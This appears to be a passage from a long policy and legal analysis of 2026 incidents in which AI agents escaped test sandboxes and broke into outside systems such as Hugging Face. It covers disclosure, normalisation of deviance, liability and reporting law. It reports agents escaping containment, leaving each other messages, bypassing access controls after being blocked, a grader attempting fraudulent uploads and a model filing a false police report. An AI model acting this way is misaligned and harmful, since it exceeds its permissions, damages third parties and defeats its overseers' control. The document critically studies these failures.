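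News stories may still have inspired people to try. Criminals were already using AI to find zero-days by May, before the summer's disclosures, although Google's announcement came a month after Anthropic had publicised Mythos. Developers could investigate whether publicity had this effect by searching banned users' conversations for mentions of publicised incidents and checking whether attempts jumped in the days after each announcement. Nobody can do the same for attackers who run open models on their own machines, and these attackers seem to account for a large share of the autumn's cases.

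### A worked example

Whether a disclosure does more good than harm depends heavily on how much detail it contains and how soon people can protect themselves.

Pell's and 999 other shops use the software with the invoice flaw. A few criminals already know about the flaw and break into four shops a week. If someone warns the public, half the shops will switch off the invoice page until the supplier has a fix, which prevents two break-ins a week. But the warning also attracts new criminals, who will break into ten of the remaining shops a week once they know how. They can start immediately if the warning is a full write-up, but need three weeks to work out the method if it is a short warning that leaves it out. When the fix arrives, it protects every shop at once.

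| Publication | Fix arrives after | Break-ins prevented | Break-ins added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 2 weeks | 4 | 0 | 4 fewer |
| Full write-up | 2 weeks | 4 | 20 | 16 more |
| Short warning | 8 weeks | 16 | 50 | 34 more |
| Full write-up | 8 weeks | 16 | 80 | 64 more |

If the fix takes *T* weeks, either publication prevents 2*T* break-ins. The full write-up adds 10*T* break-ins, so it always does net harm here. The short warning adds none in the first three weeks and 10 a week after that, for a total of 10(*T* − 3). It prevents as many break-ins as it adds when 2*T* = 10(*T* − 3), or *T* = 3.75 weeks (about 26 days). The warning is worthwhile if the supplier can finish the fix sooner than that.

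Even the full write-up is better than silence if enough criminals already know about the flaw. Suppose they are breaking into 24 shops a week instead of four. The warning then prevents 12 break-ins a week, more than the ten that newcomers add. The example also slightly understates the write-up's value, because in practice the details help defenders check whether they are exposed.

If better AI lets an agent work out the method from the short warning in three days instead of three weeks, the warning's break-even point falls from 26 days to under four. A vague announcement is then nearly as dangerous as a detailed one unless suppliers speed up too. AI helps suppliers find and fix flaws faster, but David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked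 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is optimistic about the long run but told O'Brien to expect a "transitional period" in which "the world might actually be more dangerous".

CodeWall and Hugging Face both published after the flaws had been fixed, so the technical details added little risk. ARTEX is at the other extreme because it can search for any flaw rather than exploit a particular one. No supplier can release a fix that makes it useless, and it will keep adding harm for as long as people leave old weaknesses open.

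## Are such breaches coming to be treated as normal?

Laboratories were to some extent already treating such breaches as normal before the public had heard of any. Since July 2026 the evidence mostly points the other way, because developers have halted tests, paused training and responded to alarms faster. But agents have kept getting out by similar routes, and outsiders can't yet tell whether this happens less often.

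### What Vaughan found at NASA

In normalisation of deviance, an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because earlier ones did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, warned that cold weather could affect the rubber seals that kept hot gas in, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Using data from earlier flights, they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and Challenger launched at 36°F (2°C).

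Vaughan found from the records that NASA had followed its usual procedure, though she had expected to learn that managers had knowingly broken the rules. After each flight, engineers worked out what had gone wrong with the seals and fixed it. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers and managers had together reached a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong", Vaughan wrote in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

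On this account, nobody has to be reckless. Each decision looks reasonable because the last one turned out well, even when conditions have changed. The lesson is easy to forget. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after foam insulation struck its wing, though it had seen foam come loose on earlier flights. Vaughan served on the board that investigated, and at a NASA lunch afterwards a woman told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

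### Rehberger's warning

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applied Vaughan's idea to companies that let language models take important actions. Models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in the text they read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger argued that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

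He was writing about products in use, months before the break-ins of 2026 became public, but his reasoning also applies to tests. A laboratory that has run thousands of hacking exercises without hearing a complaint may conclude that its sandbox works, even though nobody has checked. After the Hugging Face attack, Linch warned people working at AI companies that they would start to rationalise unless they set clear limits in advance.

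### Inside the laboratories

The best evidence of normalisation comes from OpenAI. Its on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June although they knew that agents were using a message board and a route to other systems. As at NASA, people saw the evidence and judged it tolerable. Information about the board also did not reach the leaders who handled the outage a week later.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to rules, because an organisation can only drift from a rule it has. OpenAI wrote in August that it was strengthening its existing plan for responding to safety incidents, so staff did have a plan, but the company did not say whether letting the run continue went against it. If the plan allowed that decision, the plan was bad and staff had not drifted from it.

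Having too much to monitor might also explain why staff missed some of the signs. Willison assumes that a developer gives a model thousands of tasks at once during training. He understands how staff might miss a few agents leaving each other messages, though he doesn't excuse it. That may be why nobody noticed the first notes in May, but it can't explain the decision on 27 June, because staff had noticed them by then.

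AISI's case fits Vaughan's account more closely. The institute had once judged internet access an acceptable risk and, by its own admission, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. NASA similarly relied on earlier flights in warmer weather. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, AISI began the tests that went wrong, and it left internet access on.

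California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a harsher account of OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also blames OpenAI's internal culture. The alleged knowing misconduct resembles what Vaughan expected to find at NASA but didn't. The two explanations, misconduct and culture, call for different remedies, because replacing a few careless managers would not change a culture in which careful people also come to accept the risk.

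The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) points to another explanation. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that is bound to happen eventually in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. "Normal" does not mean acceptable here. Some of the Hugging Face attack fits this description, such as the way a software package store became a message board. But a normal accident should surprise the operators, and OpenAI had two months of warnings. Vaughan's explanation better accounts for the failure to stop the agents, whatever first allowed them to get out.

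### One announcement after another

Meta described its breach as similar to those that other companies had already reported. Such a comparison can make an event sound less serious than it is, because readers learn what kind of incident it was but little about what the model did. According to Willison, Google decided not to publish at all, on the grounds that its model had done no harm and had stopped promptly. Those are reasons for calling the cases near misses, events that did little or no harm but could have done much more. Each time a shuttle returned with damaged seals, NASA reasoned much as Google did.

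In Meta's defence, the comparison was accurate, since Irregular's tests led to breaches at all four developers. The breaches also happened in a different order from the announcements. Google's cases date from May, and the earliest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in July dates from April, so those companies had not carried on after seeing a competitor get into trouble. The announcements are better evidence of how firms described the breaches than of how they responded to them.

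### Jokes and waning surprise

When Google confirmed its cases, Willison wrote that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if breaking into companies were a benchmark on which developers compete. He had greeted Meta's news with "Stop me if you've heard this one before", and he had already created a tag for his posts on accidental cyberattacks. Hugging Face, the main victim, joked too. By September, it had added a note for AI agents to its file on how to report security flaws, telling them there was "no need to hack us" and pointing them to a public copy of a hacking benchmark.

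Some writers worry that people have stopped reacting. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that "we have become numb to all this". He thought people now expected models to misbehave and acted only when the misbehaviour got in the way of a planned release. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) listed the incidents among his "Forever Problems".

However, people can stop being surprised by these breaches and still disapprove of them. Anyone following the news had little reason to be surprised by the fifth such announcement. Willison's joke works only because a break-in is a crime. In the same posts, he called these tests "spectacularly risky" and demanded closer monitoring, and he kept a public record of the incidents.

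The wider public reaction was strong for events that did so little known damage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call it "fierce". They use "normal technology" to mean technology that society can manage with ordinary institutions, not technology whose failures people should accept. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

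Officials did not treat the breaches as normal either. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states told it to preserve documents (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Mawson reported calls for jail time in September. California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI's agents had escaped more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026).

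### Halted tests and paused training

The developers' decisions to stop work are the best evidence against normalisation, because they lose money and time by stopping. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests, which it had not done for the tests behind the attack.

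TechSpot reports that Anthropic suspended cyber tests by outside partners and briefly halted its own. It then installed a monitor meant to stop a run as soon as a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also judged its models more harshly in September than it had in July. A company getting used to such events would more likely have grown lenient.

Both companies at least called the incidents "warning shots", which implies they were not routine. But the phrase does not commit a company to anything, and it will mean less the more often developers use it.

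On 26 September OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models. Parekh reports that an agent had escaped its sandbox six days earlier, and that OpenAI said this would not be its last pause. That could be a good sign, if OpenAI means that it will stop whenever its safeguards fall behind. It could also mean that escapes and pauses are becoming a routine part of development. Astra, whose release OpenAI had delayed in August, was its flagship product by mid-October. The delay is consistent with either reading, so what OpenAI fixed during the pauses matters more than how many there were.

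### The aviation comparison

Regular reports of failures do not necessarily mean that people tolerate the failures. Commercial flying became very safe partly because crews report mistakes that hurt nobody.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Two years later the United States set up a confidential reporting system for all airlines. NASA runs it, so that crews don't have to report to the regulator that could punish them. The regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that crews report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

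The Irregular cases suggest that AI developers could use something similar. Google's model broke into real companies in May, and an early, shared warning might have led other developers to check whether their test machines were online. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues for openness in general. He writes that Anthropic earned trust by auditing itself and publishing its findings, though he thought it could have been quicker.

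But NASA's engineers also examined the seals after each flight, and NASA launched anyway. Whether reporting prevents normalisation depends on what happens after a report.

#### Consequences

In aviation, a regulator can ground every aircraft of a type until the maker has fixed a fault. OpenAI imposed its own pauses and decided when to end them. Platformer points out that it also didn't have to publish its findings in such detail. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, expects governments to become more likely to regulate if incidents continue and laboratories can't demonstrate control. The threat of regulation may already be having an effect. On the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its testing before releases (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

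Harsh consequences can also discourage reporting, which is why the aviation system forgives honest mistakes. AI developers had a little of this protection in early 2026, when METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* included two cases that companies had shared anonymously. Another 24 came from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. METR warned that companies might have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

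#### Independent inquiry

METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate, unlike American air accident investigators, who do not need an airline's. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone again.

METR has since asked for more access in future cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The Hugging Face inquiry did not have the main model or its training data, so it could explain what the agents did better than why OpenAI had produced agents that would do it. If investigators cannot determine the cause, the company is left to decide whether it has fixed the problem.

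#### Falling rates

The number of reported break-ins can rise while safety improves. Suppose a developer finds 5 break-ins in 10,000 runs in June and 10 in 40,000 runs in September. The rate has halved, from 5 to 2.5 per 10,000 runs, even though the count has doubled. If the developer's monitors caught only half the break-ins in June and all of them in September, the true rate fell further, from 10 to 2.5 per 10,000.

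OpenAI's public list of incidents can't yet show whether they are becoming more or less frequent. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 entries by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The smaller number since then may not mean a sharp improvement, because OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of the incidents months later, and more from August and September may still come to light. A better measure would be the number of incidents per thousand runs each month, with the same search applied to every month.

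### Four signs to look for

If laboratories were coming to accept break-ins, we would expect them to respond to alarms more slowly, publish less about each incident, report only the worst cases, and let the same causes recur.

#### Slower responses

Responses have become faster, at least where the times are public.

| Alarm in 2026 | Organisation | Time until staff stopped the activity |
|---|---|---|
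| 27 June | OpenAI | They let it continue; the package store failed a week later |
| 19 July | OpenAI | About a day to block the benchmark |
| 28 July | AISI | Within an hour |
| 20 September | OpenAI | About two and a half hours |

Four alarms at two organisations are a small sample, and the September one is less reassuring than it looks. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to respond, five times the limit that OpenAI's new response rule sets for the most severe alerts. The escape led OpenAI to pause training on its best models, though it could argue that the alert was not among the most severe. Staff may have missed the deadline because the rule was new, but if they keep missing it and nobody objects, that would be a clear case of normalisation.

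#### Thinner reports

The companies' first announcements became less detailed over time. Anthropic published a long post in July, then Meta gave a statement through a spokesperson and Google gave a bare confirmation. However, in August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports that were far more detailed than their first announcements. The amount of detail seems to depend more on the company, and on how much outsiders already know, than on the date.

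#### Higher thresholds

Google seems to have a high threshold for telling the public, since it treated three break-ins as too minor to announce. OpenAI has moved towards disclosing more, and its list now includes events well short of a break-in, such as an automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports in October. By the start of that month, it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

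OpenAI was already under heavy pressure by then, so its openness may not last. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports that California also alleges OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. If so, OpenAI's reasons for leaving out the others would show its threshold for disclosure.

#### Repeat causes

The 2026 record shows this sign more clearly than any other. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package store in May and again in July, a day after tests resumed with a repaired store. The September escape went through another supporting service, which looks up website addresses. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described new controls meant to keep agents off the internet even if one such service failed. Either the controls did not yet cover that run or they did not work.

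OpenAI's fix uncomfortably resembles NASA's repeated repairs to the shuttle. NASA's repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, but OpenAI's new monitoring quickly showed that its fix had not worked, and the company stopped training within the week.

Flawed training tasks have also persisted. In April, an Anthropic review flagged more than 10% of the company's training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, TechSpot reports. In June, an OpenAI agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader marked some of the agent's resulting answers correct, Forlini reports, so the system could reward a model for bypassing access restrictions. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and disconnected models from the live internet during training and testing.

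## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks in?

A developer that did not intend its agent to enter another company's systems is more likely to lose a civil case than a criminal one. The main American hacking law punishes people who mean to enter a computer without permission, and no evidence suggests that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google meant their models to do that. A firm that deliberately sends its agent into a stranger's systems can't claim it lacked intent, so its defence depends mostly on whether it had permission. The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack were only weeks or months old in early December 2026, and lawyers were still largely predicting what courts would do.

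### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), it is a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Other provisions cover damage, and victims can also bring civil suits. In July the legal news site Above the Law went through these elements in *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* and found nearly all of them in OpenAI's own announcement, but it could not settle whose intent counts.

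#### Access

A person can access a computer by releasing software that does so. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites a case in which Porsche's remote update to its cars caused unintended damage, and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars.

When an AI agent acts outside its instructions, it is harder to attribute the access to a person or company. American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for the company's benefit. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack would produce something like an indictment with a confession. Ohm is right about how the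 conduct would look, but a model is not an employee, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat it like one.

#### Authorisation

This element is easy to prove for Hugging Face, where the agents used other people's credentials and unknown flaws. It is also fairly easy to prove for the Australian Medicare portal, where the agent kept going after repeated blocks. It is much harder to prove for the German wiki and the State Department's visa form, because anyone could use them.

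One court has already applied the Act to an AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but against Amazon's wishes. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, the judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Act and ordered it to stop. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird's advice to companies, notes that the order was on hold during an appeal. The case suggests that courts won't excuse a company merely because software made the individual choices. But Perplexity built its agent to shop on sites like Amazon and knew that Amazon objected, whereas OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face.

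#### Intent

Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, which *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) identifies as the central problem. Under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for these cases.

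Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He thinks only the first company could say it hadn't known its models might do this.

Anthropic's figures give his argument some support. Its models entered outside systems in about one run in 23,500. A developer that did 100,000 more runs under the same conditions could hardly claim to be surprised by a break-in, because it should expect about four. If the runs were independent, the chance of having none would be under 2%.

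But knowledge may not be enough. In 1986 Congress changed the basic offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally" accessing a computer, to require a higher level of intent. A developer that expects a few break-ins and would much prefer none is reckless, perhaps very reckless, but doesn't intend them in the ordinary sense.

Alston & Bird also raises wilful blindness, the rule that people can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. Under the Supreme Court decision the firm cites, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps not to learn it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated the alarm before letting the run continue. Letting it continue was bad judgement, but it wasn't wilful blindness, because they had tried to learn the facts. Knowing that agents could get out also falls short of intending them to enter another company.

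The warnings weaken OpenAI's position. Above the Law wrote that the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness, but it published that a month before OpenAI disclosed the warnings.

#### Damage or loss

Obtaining information is enough for the basic offence, so prosecutors would not need to prove damage at Hugging Face. For cases with damage, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a provision with a recklessness standard could cover a company that tests a capable model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then "recklessly causes damage", so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional, which is in doubt.

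A victim who sues usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face rebuilt compromised machines and hired forensic specialists, so it would probably meet that threshold easily. A small business might not. If a stray agent got into Pell's, and Pell's spent $3,000 on an investigator and $1,500 on restoring its records, its $4,500 in losses would be too low.

The Act also bars civil suits over the negligent design of software. A developer would surely cite this clause and argue that a badly trained model is negligently designed software. A plaintiff could answer that the complaint is about how the developer ran the model, not how it designed it.

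### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) reports that it infected some 6,000 machines within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had meant to expose weak security without crashing anything, but the copies multiplied much faster than he expected. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received probation, community service and a fine.

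In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI and how its case differed from that of Morris, whose worm was "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

In both cases, an experiment got out of control and the software continued without further direction. Neither Morris nor OpenAI wanted to harm the victims. The appeal court ruled in 1991 that the government had to prove only that Morris intended the access, not that he intended the damage. It upheld his conviction even though he hadn't chosen each machine individually, so a defendant need not know in advance exactly which computers a program will enter.

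The comparison with Morris fails because he designed his worm to get into other people's computers, and it did. OpenAI told its agents to attack targets inside a test and tried to keep them there, but contained them poorly. The cases would be closer if Morris had built the worm for a closed laboratory network and failed to disconnect that network from the outside. One of Schneier's readers objected on much the same grounds, saying that prosecutors had proved Morris's intent and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

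The Foundation for American Innovation draws a more hopeful parallel with the worm, which it regards as a lucky accident because a domestic mistake gave institutions time to prepare for malicious attacks. That is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't affect who should pay for the accident.

### A firm that aims its agent on purpose

Alston & Bird separates three situations: a user tells an agent to hack, a user gives vague instructions that lead to hacking, or the agent does something nobody anticipated. In the first, the firm expects courts to treat the agent as a tool and look for intent in the person who used it. CodeWall's attack on McKinsey fits this situation. People at CodeWall approved the target and started the agent, so access and intent are not in serious doubt. CodeWall therefore depends on its claim that McKinsey's disclosure policy authorised the test.

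A presidential order of June 2026 also makes such firms more likely targets for prosecution. It directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage computers illegally. The order doesn't change what is illegal, and its wording better fits someone who directs an agent to break in than someone who loses control of one.

#### The policy on good-faith research

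CodeWall's other possible protection is a Justice Department policy from May 2022. Under that policy, federal prosecutors should decline to charge someone under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

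CodeWall can point out that it reported the flaw promptly and that McKinsey fixed it quickly. But CodeWall uses its break-ins as marketing, which is hard to reconcile with the word "solely", and it hardly needed to read employees' search histories to show that the flaw existed. Even so, a prosecutor would probably be reluctant to bring a case, because McKinsey helped edit the write-up.

Those conditions don't cover who must pick the target, so an agent that picks its own isn't automatically outside the policy. A company might qualify if it restricted the agent to systems whose owners invite testing and had it stop at the first proof of a flaw. Without such limits, the company would struggle to show that it had designed the work to avoid harm, especially if, like CodeWall, it had seen its agent delete a database during development. It also couldn't easily defend itself by claiming both that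 it never intended the access and that it intended the access as research.

The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so states can still prosecute and victims can still sue. It also would not help OpenAI with the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were trying to pass a test and nobody was researching Hugging Face's security.

### Outside the United States

CodeWall is based in London, so British law matters to it at least as much as American law. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. A developer whose agent goes beyond its instructions would have much the same defence as in America. A firm that deliberately directs its agent at a target would be worse off than in America, because Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research.

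Australian law may suit these cases better. Under the federal Criminal Code, a person "causes" unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, which could cover an employee who starts a run. The offence still requires intent and knowledge, but prosecutors can attribute both to a company by proving that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. In the Medicare case, they would look for evidence that OpenAI had become used to agents getting past restrictions. This route is untested against an AI developer, and a company that had set up controls but implemented them badly would have a reasonable defence.

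The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, makes it easier to claim compensation without proving fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive would do little for victims like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and a model under test is not yet on the market.

### Negligence, consumer protection and contract

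Negligence fits a stray agent better than hacking law does, because a plaintiff has to show only that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, describes the incidents as close to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. The record supports this, since OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alarm, and nobody checked whether the machines in Irregular's tests were online. Running a model with its safeguards off is weaker evidence of carelessness because it is common practice and has a good purpose, though a common practice can still be careless.

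Plaintiffs would face two obstacles. Many American courts refuse damages for purely financial loss when the defendant has not injured anyone or damaged property, and it is arguable whether altered data counts as property. Developers could also argue that the victims were partly at fault, because the little-known website lacked common protections and a security company's own scanner leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 used.

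Consumer protection law avoids the problem of intent in another way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so they could argue that a developer misled the public about how safely it tests. But most victims of the break-ins were not the developer's customers, and a court order or fine doesn't necessarily compensate them.

A contract between a developer and its evaluation partner mainly settles which of them bears the cost. Suppose the developer pays the owner of a hacked website $50,000. If the partner had promised to isolate the machines, the developer could try to recover the money from it. If the contract did not mention internet access, each company would blame the other. Anthropic has described a misunderstanding with Irregular, which suggests such a dispute could happen. The website's owner is not a party to the contract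 and could sue both companies for negligence whatever its terms.

### The lawsuits

Hugging Face has the strongest claim against OpenAI but has chosen not to sue, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). Others have sued, and Hugging Face still could, because the CFAA gives victims two years from the date they discover the damage.

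| Plaintiff | Date (2026) | Defendants | Main claim | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | 29 September | OpenAI | OpenAI broke California's computer crime law | An order against unauthorised access |
| Four advocacy groups | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Developing AI they can't control is unlawful or unfair business | A court order |
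| State of California | 16 November | OpenAI | OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about safeguards | Penalties and court orders |

LASST's case is the most directly about hacking. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The California law LASST relies on has two advantages over the federal Act. It covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission, and anyone who causes somebody or something else to do so. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

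LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, under which a developer can't defend itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out one defence but doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. OpenAI called the breach serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

The weakest part of LASST's case may be its claim that it was harmed. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and it says it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing people about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in an earlier case, so the argument is credible, but a judge could dismiss the case on this ground without deciding whether OpenAI broke the hacking law.

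The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed a much broader case, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LASST's Whitmer is among their lawyers. The complaint lists incidents well beyond hacking, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. This breadth makes the case politically striking but legally harder, because the five companies' records differ a great deal.

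California's case seems the most dangerous for OpenAI. The state's Attorney General doesn't have to show a personal loss, and argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI's assurances about secure, monitored testing were misleading. The second claim rests on OpenAI's public statements, which are easier to prove than anyone's intent. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", which may be true but doesn't answer the allegations.

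Penalties alone might not trouble OpenAI. The maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the total would be $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. An order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests models would probably cost the company more.

#### Official investigations

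Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, writing that the company "may have violated State and federal law", according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama and California followed with subpoenas. Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It also reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a court on 28 September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

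On the criminal side, lawyers were still debating whether federal hacking charges were possible at all when Johnson surveyed the legal options in October.

### Who should pay?

Some politicians want a simpler rule. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the Senate hearing, put it as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Taken literally, this is strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness. It would help the owner of a small hacked website, who cannot find out what happened inside an AI laboratory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI developers should be liable for what they build, and criticised them for seeking liability shields.

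Corporate liability requires a defendant, and Lopez (2026) warns in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that it doesn't cover agents with no owner. This gap did not matter in the developers' own break-ins, because a company had started every run. It would matter if someone ran an open-weight model and the victims could not trace that person.

The defendant also needs enough money to pay the victims. Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The warning matches what the outside lawyers have concluded, though it isn't an admission of fault, because companies preparing to sell shares list every risk they can think of. According to the four groups' complaint, Anthropic added in an amended filing in November that a catastrophic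 AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A developer could afford to compensate Hugging Face or Pell's under almost any liability rule, but victims of a catastrophe on that scale could win in court and still not be paid.

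## What must be reported, to whom and how fast?

A victim can't sue the right company until it learns whose agent broke in, and AI laws don't require the developer to tell the victim. California requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to the state. The European Union has a similar rule, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for disasters, and no break-in of 2026 clearly met their thresholds. Data breach law covers much smaller events, but it puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the break-in.

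### Three state laws, one definition

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

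An incident counts if a person is injured or dies because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or because the developer lost control of a model. It also counts if a "catastrophic risk" materialises. The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

One kind of incident must be reported even if it causes no injury or damage. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

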